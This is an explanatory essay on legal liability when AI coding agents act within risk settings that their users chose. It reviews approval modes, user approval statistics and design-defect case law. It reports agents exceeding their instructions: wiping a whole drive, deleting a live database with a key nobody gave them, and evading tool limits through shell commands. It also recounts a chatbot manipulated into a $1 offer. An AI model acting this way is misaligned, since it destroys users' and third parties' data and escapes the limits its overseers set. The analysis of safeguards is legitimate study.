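# Who Bears Liability When an AI System Acts Within Risk Settings Its User Chose

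## Risk settings and the ways a person can be held liable

Many AI systems let users decide how much risk the system takes. A risk setting is any control that does this, such as a switch that stops a coding program from asking for approval or a menu that makes a car's driving software more assertive. The default is the setting that applies if nobody changes it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is hard to assign when a system stays within the chosen setting and still does damage. The user chose the setting, a company designed it, and the injured person may have had no part in either decision.

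Suppose a web designer's hosting account includes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by running commands and sending requests over the internet. By default, the agent asks before running each command. The designer switches it to act without asking and tells it to test how a checkout page handles heavy traffic. Without doing anything the setting forbids, the agent sends the traffic to a web address it finds in an old file. That address now belongs to a florist, whose online shop goes down for a Saturday and loses $8,000 in orders.

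The developer is the company that designed the agent and decided which settings it would have. The hosting company is the deployer, a business that configures an AI system and uses it or offers it to others (some statutes define the word differently). The web designer, who chose the setting, is the user. The florist is a bystander, someone who neither chose the setting nor agreed to it. One firm can fill two roles. For example, a business that runs an agent on its own accounts is both deployer and user.

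### The routes to liability

The florist could try suing the developer, the hosting company or the web designer for negligence, which is liability for carelessness. Under UK law, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the injured person must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a loss that the breach caused. American courts require much the same. The duty does not depend on earlier dealings between the two sides. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) traces the modern law to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 British case which established that people must take reasonable care towards those they can foresee injuring.

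A claim against the user is difficult because the harm may not have been foreseeable. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program and write a message, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* doubts that users can foresee much beyond such obvious steps, at least until the hazards of agents become common knowledge. However, courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the florist can argue that a person who lets software send heavy traffic unwatched can guess that it might hit the wrong machine. A court can also judge whether switching off the approval step was itself careless. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a driver who never had the car's brakes checked is negligent, and one who knows they are bad and drives anyway is reckless. A web designer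 who clicked past a clear warning looks more like the reckless driver.

Under strict product liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove carelessness. American law adopted this rule in the mid-twentieth century because injured people had such difficulty proving a manufacturer's negligence, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The rule is strictest for mistakes in making a single unit. For a design defect, which every unit shares, many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which brings the test closer to negligence. A risk setting is part of the design, since every copy of the agent has it. Only those who make or supply a product face this kind of claim, so the defendant may be the developer or perhaps the hosting company, but hardly ever the user. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers.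 Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976).

The florist faces an obstacle that a pedestrian hit by a car would not, because the florist lost only money. American courts generally don't let a stranger recover purely financial loss in negligence or strict product liability, with exceptions that differ from state to state. The claim would be stronger if the traffic had wiped the florist's order records, at least where courts count data as property.

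Contract law enforces promises between the people who made them. The web designer accepted the hosting company's terms, and the hosting company has an agreement with the developer, but the florist signed nothing. Each agreement may shift the cost of an accident in either direction. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Google's promise to customers of its Duet AI tool that it would take on the legal risk if anyone challenged them on copyright grounds. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), says such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". It adds that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer from a party that designed or controlled the agent in practice. A clause that puts all the risk of the no-asking setting on the user may therefore decide who finally bears the cost, but it leaves the florist's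 own claim against the developer in place.

A person can also be liable for what somebody else did. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the test as control over the manner of the work as well as the result. If the web designer works for a studio, the florist can sue the studio. Similarly, under the law of agency, a representative's acts bind the person represented if they fall within the representative's actual or apparent authority. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot owe anything, so courts will probably treat it as the instrument of whoever put it to work. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether that person authorised the conduct, and a setting labelled "act without asking" looks much like an authorisation.

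Courts have already applied some of this reasoning to AI. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a bereavement refund that its chatbot had promised a customer against company policy. In a passage quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, the tribunal member faulted the airline for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which is the language of negligence. Like the florist, the customer had lost only money, but the customer had dealt directly with the airline, while the florist had dealt directly with no one. Under agency law, the software vendor could also be directly liable. PYMNTS reports that a US court let discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

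*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) reduces the tort question to two variables, the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. If at least one is stable, courts can usually assign responsibility. A person who has ChatGPT draft a contract that turns out to contain errors will probably bear the loss, as they would with a word processor. Autonomous agents make both variables unstable, but a risk setting restores a little control and foreseeability. The developer decided what the agent may do unasked, so it can hardly call that whole category of conduct unforeseeable, and the user made a choice that the software can record. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts ordinary product liability where the AI worked as a bounded tool, but argues that courts should examine the interaction itself where a person and an AI shared authority over time. It also argues that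 whether records were kept matters, because missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

### Whether software is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and for decades American courts hesitated to classify software as one. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its failures resemble bad service or a broken contract more than a badly made object. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, though it includes other items whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Lubin (2025), in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, surveyed all fifty states and found no agreement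 on the definition. Some states require a product to be tangible, others read the word more broadly, and others leave it undefined. The European Union settled the question in 2024 with a directive that counts software as a product.

Many US courts have recently begun to ask whether the particular defect alleged in a complaint resembles a flaw in a physical product, instead of classifying the app as a whole. Quinn Emanuel's *Does Product Liability Have Physical Boundaries?* associates this approach above all with courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region for the western states, and with the litigation over minors' addiction to social media. A federal court in California took the same approach to Uber's ride-hailing app in 2024 and let strict liability claims over some of its safety features go ahead, according to the legal blogger Bexis (2025). Other courts still judge the app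 as a whole.

A federal court in Florida applied this approach to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. A mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots, and the company argued that it provided a service. As McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain, the court treated the app as a product because the complaint alleged harm from defects in its design, but did not extend that treatment to claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. One alleged defect was that users could not exclude indecent content, so part of the complaint concerned a setting that the developer had not built. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the ruling confirms that courts are using the reasoning from social media cases for standalone AI systems.

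*Garcia* decided only that the claims could proceed, and developers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. California's Judicial Council has coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, but the name does not settle the legal question. Families were still fighting those cases in San Francisco on December 1, 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

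The defect-by-defect approach favours the injured person in claims about risk settings. A switch, its default and the permissions behind it are engineering choices that express no ideas, so a court that separates design from expression should find them among the most product-like parts of an agent.

### How much control the developer keeps

A developer need not offer a risk setting at all, and one that does can keep a great deal of control or almost none. Clatterbuck and colleagues, in work that OpenAI funded, lay out seven designs. Their subject is an agent's attitude to risk, roughly how much weight it gives to bad outcomes against good ones. Two people can rank two restaurants alike and agree on the odds of getting a table, and one will still gamble on the better place while the other books the safe one. A setting that fixes how often an agent must ask first does something else, since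 it limits what the agent may do alone, but the same range of designs is open to the developer. From least developer control to most, the seven are:

1. Pure deference: the agent copies its own user's attitude to risk and tries to predict what that user would do.
2. Deference with guardrails: the agent copies the user, except where the developer considers the user's attitude unreasonable.
3. Adjustable defaults: the agent starts from the developer's default and moves part of the way towards the user.
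4. Group calibration: the agent takes on the attitude common among people of the user's demographic group.
5. A fixed menu: the developer builds several versions, each with its own fixed attitude, and the user picks one.
6. Adjustment by context: the developer decides everything, but makes the agent more cautious in some settings, for instance when a financial agent handles large sums.
7. One fixed profile: every user gets the same attitude to risk everywhere.

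The web designer's agent is most like the fixed menu, because the developer decided what each switch position permits and the designer chose between positions. Further up the list, more of the agent's conduct traces back to the user. The authors suggest that very accurate deference may reduce developers' legal liability, though a developer's choice to defer is still a design decision.

They expect real products to cluster around two models. A proxy agent represents its user and should take the risks the user would take, much as an estate executor or a press officer acts as the person they represent would. An off-the-shelf tool exists to get good results. Experts set its attitude to risk, and the user's only control is to make an informed choice among a few versions with known track records. The authors' example is a menu of model investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In hypothetical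 performance from 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio, with 30% in stocks, returned 8.1% a year and at worst lost 14.0%. The aggressive one, with 80% in stocks, returned 10.0% and at worst lost 44.4%. No portfolio on the menu held only stocks. A complaint that a proxy took too much risk leads first to the user whose habits it copied, while the same complaint about a tool raises the questions of whether the riskiest version should have been on the menu and whether the user could tell what it did.

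### Who suffers the harm, and whether anyone altered the product

The investment menu is a good model for consent only when the risk falls on the person choosing. An investor who picks the aggressive portfolio and loses has lost their own money. Clatterbuck and colleagues reason that people who select a risk profile take some responsibility for the risk to themselves, and courts have ways to apply that reasoning when the user sues. If the agent had crashed the web designer's own site, the choice of setting would count against the designer's claim. If the florist sues, that choice may show that the designer was at fault, but it is no reason to reduce the florist's compensation, because the florist didn't choose the setting.

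A user also cannot give permission on a third party's behalf. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity AI's shopping agent, which logged into users' Amazon accounts at their direction but, PYMNTS reports, without Amazon's permission. The case was before the Ninth Circuit by June. Third parties have also begun to sue developers over what users do. In a suit filed in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life seeks to hold OpenAI responsible after a person used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* lists the alleged wrongs as interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law.

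Liability also depends on whether the user chose a setting the developer offered or altered the product to get behaviour the developer had ruled out. The web designer used a switch that shipped with the agent, and the developer, having built both positions, will struggle to describe either as misuse. A user who rewrites the agent's code to remove a block on deleting files has made something the developer did not sell, and much of the blame may shift to that user. On the list of seven designs, a guardrail marks the border between choosing a setting and altering the product.

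Some conduct is hard to place on either side of that border. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a user who talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1. The user didn't change any code or select any setting. They only typed messages of the kind the chatbot was built to receive, but they got a result the dealership never intended. The dealership did not have to honour the offer. Fullpath, the company that designed the chatbot, accepted accountability for the flaw.

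## How agent settings work and what users do with them

Coding agents have risk settings much like the web designer's switch. These settings, called approval modes, determine which of the agent's actions need a human's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI document the modes of their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in detail.

### Approval modes in Claude Code and Codex

Each mode settles which actions the agent can take unchecked and who checks the others.

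| Product and mode | What runs unchecked | Who or what checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | The user |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Reading files; editing, moving and deleting files in the project folder | The user |
| Claude Code, auto (default) | Reading files; editing files in the project folder | A second AI model, the classifier |
| Claude Code, bypass | Almost everything | The user, for a few actions such as deleting the home folder |
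| Codex, read-only | Reading files | The user |
| Codex, default | Reading files; editing files and running commands in the project folder, without network access | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same as the default | A reviewer agent |
| Codex, full access | Everything | Nobody |

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier normally blocks the agent from sending sensitive data to outside addresses, changing live systems or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The company recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access.

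Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode began to replace Manual mode as the default on individual and team plans in August 2026. With a few exceptions, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person opens a session in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. (The settings files still use the name `default` for Manual mode.) The change matters for liability because someone whose copy of Claude Code acted without asking permission in early 2026 had deliberately turned off the prompts, whereas today that person may never have changed the setting, in which case Anthropic chose the level of risk.

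OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy sets when the agent must ask to go beyond those limits. As of May 2026, commands had no network access by default. That default would have mattered to the florist, because the agent would have had to ask before sending any traffic. A user can also turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, so the agent never asks but can't change anything outside its folder.

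OpenAI added Auto-review in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) says that users previously chose between frequent approvals and full access, which removed the friction of approvals "at the expense of oversight". The settings file also offered combinations in between, but users had to know about them.

Users are given very different amounts of information when they loosen a setting. The first time Claude Code starts in auto mode by default, it displays a notice with a link to the documentation. A user can also switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, without a confirmation step. Bypass mode takes more effort because the user must enable it when starting the program, usually with a command that contains the word "dangerously". A dialog then asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission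 checks. The program closes if they decline, and the dialog does not return in later sessions once they accept. An organisation can also record the acceptance in its own settings, so an employee may never see the warning. OpenAI's Codex app has a menu with "Default permissions", "Full access" and a custom option, and its documentation marks full access as not recommended.

### Limits that users cannot remove

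An individual user can remove most of these limits. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code normally prompts the user before running a command that it recognises as deleting the home folder or the root of the drive. Since a recent version, users have been able to turn off that prompt too by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic also warns that the check misses some commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an earlier version of the same documentation, lists other actions that no mode approves automatically, including the use of any connected tool whose maker has marked it as needing the user's answer.

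Employees face the firmest limits because an administrator can control their settings. In Claude Code, an administrator can remove bypass mode or auto mode for everyone in the organization and lock rules that block particular commands in every mode. OpenAI lets administrators restrict who or what may review Codex's requests. A freelancer like the web designer has no administrator, so the only limits are those the developer built and those the freelancer chose to keep.

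Defaults also differ between products. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. With its built-in tools, Cursor could change files inside and outside the project folder without asking. Google's Gemini CLI asked before changing a file in the project and refused access to files outside it. Two users who never opened a settings menu could therefore give the same instruction and run different risks.

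### How often users approve

Users approve nearly all the permission prompts that agents show them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic post from earlier in 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are for harmless, routine commands. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, which suggests that they do push back when they have something to judge.

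Users also choose to see fewer approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. As The Decoder reported, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic attributed the increase partly to growing trust and partly to users adjusting the product to their preferences, since the default at the time required them to approve each action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them had replaced advance approval with watching the agent and stepping in.

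By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do nearly anything. A log showing that a user was in Manual mode may therefore be weak evidence of what the agent could do without asking.

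Many software developers say they approve some agent actions without close review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code the agent wrote.

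In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported doing this more often than their peers for most types of action. The survey can't explain these differences, and its participants were not a representative sample. But its results give little support to a court that expects a warning about past accidents to change users' habits.

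Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

These results probably make human review look worse than it is. The testers were not working on their own projects and faced no consequences for mistakes, and Anthropic was arguing for a new default. The classifier also did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted. Anthropic acknowledged then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The artificial conditions are less likely to explain the fall in attention over a session,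 because they stayed the same throughout.

### Repeated approval as evidence of consent

Both Anthropic and outside researchers conclude that a click on "approve" is weak evidence of a considered decision. Anthropic says the 97% approval rate suggests many people click reflexively, and that the prompts place the burden of review on users. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

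Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to run an ordinary build command on a project containing a malicious component. The prompt shows only the command, but running it lets the component read the user's login keys. In their study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, failures of user review contributed to 105 cases. Approval was automatic in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable.

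The user's instruction usually sets the goal and leaves the method open, so it doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred.

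The scope of an instruction is also hard to judge. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

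A user who picks a looser mode after a clear warning has made a more deliberate choice than one who clicks through yet another prompt after dozens of others. Picking the looser mode is good evidence that the user agreed to unsupervised work, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to any particular act. A developer that has measured how rarely its customers refuse a request will also find it hard to argue that it expected them to catch its agent's mistakes, whether or not a court would call the looser mode a design defect.

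### Three incidents

An agent can break an instruction without exceeding its setting. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. A user who writes "never delete anything" and then selects bypass mode has asked for a limit without setting one. Three things restrict an agent: its approval mode, the access its passwords and accounts give it, and its instructions. In the following incidents, the agents respected some of these restrictions but not others.

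In late 2025, a Greek photographer who gave his name as Tassos M. was using Google's Antigravity to build a program for sorting photos. He had chosen Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without the user's input. Windows Central reports that he needed to restart a server and asked the agent to clear the cache, a store of temporary files. The agent wiped his whole D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. He had most of the files on another drive but could not recover the rest.

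When asked, the agent said it had never had permission to do this. The setting did give it permission, because Turbo mode allowed it to run commands without asking, but the agent went beyond its instruction, which covered only the cache. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that Tassos accepted part of the blame. He argued that responsibility was shared between the user who trusted the tool and the company that built it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. Google said it was investigating.

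The second case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted one customer system for 13 hours. Amazon said the system was Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, and that the outage affected a single region and led to no customer inquiries.

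Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a faulty set of access rights), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or through manual action. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that users configure what Kiro may do and that by default it asks before acting. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

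On both accounts, Kiro stayed within its permissions. The dispute is over whether the people who set those permissions too loosely caused the outage. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* points out that a person could have made the same mistake, but an AI agent made it. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it saw a weakness in its procedures as well as in one employee's configuration. The distinction between human error and AI error would hardly matter to an outside customer, because Amazon made the agent, ran it and employed the engineers. If three separate companies had filled those roles, "user error" would have been the developer's main defence.

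PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on April 24, 2026. It was using the Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test copy of its system. The agent had a problem with its login details. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent then found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. A single request destroyed the live database and the backups attached to it.

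The rental companies lost reservations and had to do emergency work by hand. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS later recovered its data with Railway's help. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane (lifeof_jer) blamed systemic failures at two vendors, Cursor and Railway. The Tech Outlook reports that he criticised Cursor's guardrails and faulted Railway for deleting storage without asking for confirmation and for keeping the backups in the same place as the data.

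This agent strayed furthest from what its user wanted. It left the test environment, used a key that nobody had given it for the task, and by its own account ran a destructive action without being asked. It also exceeded its approval mode if Cursor's settings required it to get approval before sending such a request. The key carried broad powers and Railway accepted the command, so no technical limit stopped the agent. Cursor could point to PocketOS for leaving a powerful key in a file the agent could read. PocketOS could reply that it chose to let the agent work on a test system, not to let it search for keys to the live one. The rental companies had no say in where PocketOS left the key or in its decision to use the agent.

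Sometimes an agent gets past a limit that the user set. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a rule restricted the agent's built-in tools but could be bypassed with shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. For instance, an agent barred from deleting a file with its built-in tool could still delete it with the command `rm`. These users have a stronger claim against the developer than Tassos does. They chose the cautious setting and the product failed to enforce it, so the developer can't argue that they accepted the risk.

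## When offering a risky setting is itself a design defect

A person harmed after someone loosens an agent's settings usually can't argue that the agent broke a limit, because the looser setting removed it. They can still argue that the developer should have designed the menu of settings differently. American courts have dealt with similar arguments for half a century, mostly in cases about machines whose makers made a safety feature optional for the buyer. Those cases are the closest existing law, though nobody can be sure how judges will apply them to software settings.

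### The tests for a design defect

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than its users reasonably expect. The model jury instructions in New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999) use the example of a bicycle whose brakes don't hold when a rider would expect them to. New Jersey judges give this instruction only in rare cases, where the defect is obvious. It would suit a setting that doesn't do what users would expect from its name. If an agent deleted files in a "read-only" mode, jurors could recognize the defect without an engineer's help. The test is less useful to someone who chose "full access", since that name suggests that the agent can do almost anything. It also fits bystanders badly, because the florist never used the agent and had no expectations about it.

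Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its usefulness and cost. Chief Judge DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), listed seven factors for New York juries:

1. how useful the product is to the public and to the individual user;
2. how likely it is to cause injury;
3. whether a safer design was available;
4. whether the maker could have made the product safer while keeping it functional and reasonably priced;
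5. whether the injured person could have avoided the harm by using the product carefully;
6. how aware of the danger that person can be presumed to have been;
7. whether the maker could spread the cost of a safer design.

The factors on care and awareness would weaken the web designer's claim for damage to the designer's own site, because the designer knew the prompts were off. They would strengthen the florist's claim, because the florist knew nothing of the agent and could not have guarded against it.

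In many states the injured person must also point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the maker could feasibly have adopted. The *Restatement (Third)*, as ALFA International's *When No Good Deed Goes Unpunished* quotes it, calls a design defective when such an alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson, the *Restatement*'s reporters, argued in 1998 that American courts had reached a consensus on how to judge designs. Courts still differ over who must prove what. In California, according to HunterMaclean's *The Risks & Benefits of Offering Optional Safety Devices*, an injured person need only show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its danger. An AI developer sued there would have to prove this about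 its no-asking mode.

The alternative design must be safer overall. Under the New Jersey instructions, if a proposed design would make the product more dangerous in general, it doesn't matter that it would have prevented one particular accident. That rule could defeat a claim that an agent should ask a human about every command, because Anthropic could reply that, in its own test, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. An injured person would do better to propose a narrower change, such as blocking network access by default, as Codex does.

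### What a claim can attack

A plaintiff can challenge a menu of settings over its default, its riskiest option, or how easily users can reach that option. Each challenge implies a different alternative design.

An injured person who challenges the default proposes the same menu with a more cautious starting setting. They can easily show that this is feasible, because the developer already sells the product with that setting available. ALFA International says that when a guard is optional, the maker has presumably developed and tested it, so the injured person doesn't need to pay an expert to design an alternative. The consumer expectations test may also help, because people who have never opened a settings menu can plausibly say that they expected a new product not to touch files outside their project.

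Tractors show how much a default can matter. Penn State Extension's *Rollover Protection for Farm Tractor Operators* reports that American manufacturers sold protective roll bars and cabs as an option on most models between 1967 and 1985, and that few farmers bought them. In 1985 manufacturers voluntarily began fitting them to all new tractors above 20 horsepower. The comparison with software isn't exact, because farmers had to pay extra for this protection, while changing a software setting is usually free. But in both cases, people who don't make a choice get the default.

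A plaintiff who challenges the riskiest setting argues that the developer should not have offered it. The developer will reply that a cautious setting was available, but that may not be enough. Trial Magazine describes a suit by a mother whose son suffered serious injuries involving a cigarette lighter. A federal court in Colorado rejected the manufacturer's argument that the lighter could not be unreasonably dangerous for lack of a child-resistant device, particularly since it already had an on/off safety switch. A developer that offers a mode with prompts might likewise have to justify offering one without them.

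The best justification for offering a looser mode is that some jobs need it. On an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, approval prompts slow the work and protect very little. New York courts also consider how a ruling would affect the range of products available to consumers. The injured person can respond by proposing to keep the mode with a few safeguards, such as a prompt before the agent deletes a whole drive. Claude Code's bypass mode already has a safeguard of this kind, and Anthropic would have to explain why it also gave users a way to turn that safeguard off.

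A claim about ease of access would keep every option but require more effort or more information before a user could choose the risky ones. The developer might require a typed confirmation instead of a keystroke, or make the looser mode expire at the end of each session. These changes are inexpensive, and users who want the mode can still turn it on. Someone who loosened a setting by pressing the wrong key could rely on the consumer expectations test, since few people expect one keystroke to remove a safeguard. The developer would mainly reply that extra friction drives users to worse workarounds, such as the very broad standing approvals that many Claude Code users have already written.

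### Scarangella and the informed buyer

The leading case on optional safety equipment is the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). Concetta Scarangella drove school buses for Huntington Coach. In September 1988 a colleague reversed a bus into her in the company's yard and severely injured her. Huntington had bought the bus that year, along with nine others, from Thomas Built Buses. Thomas had offered an alarm that would sound automatically in reverse gear, and Huntington had declined it.

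Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, had worked there for more than 30 years and ran a fleet of 190 buses. He said he had declined the alarm because "it screams". The yard was in a residential neighbourhood, where the company already had trouble with neighbours over noise, and parking the buses took a lot of reversing. He told drivers to be careful and to sound the ordinary horn instead. Scarangella argued that every school bus needs an alarm because the driver always has a large blind spot behind the bus, but she offered no specific evidence.

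The court ruled for Thomas. It held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three conditions are met:

1. Knowledge: the buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the feature is available.
2. Safe normal use: there are normal circumstances in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. Ability to weigh: the buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without the feature, given how the buyer plans to use the product.

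In *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc*, Judge Pigott (2009) later explained how the facts of *Scarangella* satisfied each condition. Huntington had long experience of school buses and knew about the alarm. Its buses reversed only in the yard, where there were no schoolchildren or other outsiders on foot. The company could weigh the noise against the danger and train its drivers accordingly, which Thomas could not do.

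The usual reason for holding a maker strictly liable is that it is best placed to find and correct design flaws. If the buyer is better placed to judge the risk, that reason disappears and the decision becomes the buyer's responsibility. But the person who loses the claim may not have made the decision. Scarangella's employer, not Scarangella, had refused the alarm. Ausness, in *Risky Business* (2011), finds it somewhat surprising that courts let employers make this choice, since employers do not face the danger themselves and may choose badly. ALFA International adds that an injured employee can usually get only workers' compensation from the employer, which may make a court less willing to excuse the maker.

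The florist had even less to do with the decision than Scarangella did. If a court found that the web designer met all three conditions, the agent would not be legally defective, and both the florist's and the designer's strict liability claims over the missing prompts would fail. The florist's lawyers would stress that the danger in *Scarangella* was almost entirely to people inside the company, whereas an agent with internet access can harm anyone.

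### Multi-purpose machines and dangerous normal use

*Scarangella* built on an older argument about machines with many uses. In December 1972 a logging worker lost control of a loader, which left a slippery road and fatally pinned him against a telephone pole. The employer had bought the loader without a roll-over frame, which the employer could have ordered through the manufacturer. In *Biss v. Tenneco, Inc*, Justice Simons (1978) reasoned that the danger of rolling over "increases or lessens according to the job and site", so a buyer who knew the frame was available was the right person to weigh cost against function. A maker might not want to fit such a frame to every machine because, as ALFA International notes, it can stop a tractor from passing under low orchard branches.

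AI agents have far more uses than a loader. A mode that never asks permission may be harmless in a disposable virtual machine but disastrous on a computer with credentials for a live database. Often the user knows which of these they have and the developer doesn't.

*Passante* shows the limit of this argument. Samuel Passante was working at a warehouse, standing on the folding lip of a dock leveler, a hinged ramp that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. The truck pulled away and he fell. The leveler's manufacturer also sold a device that locks trailers to the dock, which Passante's employer knew about but had decided against. The manufacturer had warned in its brochure that a trailer could creep forward even with the brakes set and the wheels blocked. The court held, by four votes to three, that the manufacturer and the seller had not shown that normal use without the lock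 was reasonably safe, so the design claim could continue.

Judge Smith, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the safe-use condition. In his view, it was enough that some buyers could use the ramp normally and do without the lock. It was then up to buyers to judge whether they needed it. He also noted that the cheapest lock would have added more than 50% to the price. Smith's reading has since gained ground. In *Fasolas*, Judge Rivera quoted this passage from his dissent as though it were the court's own clarification.

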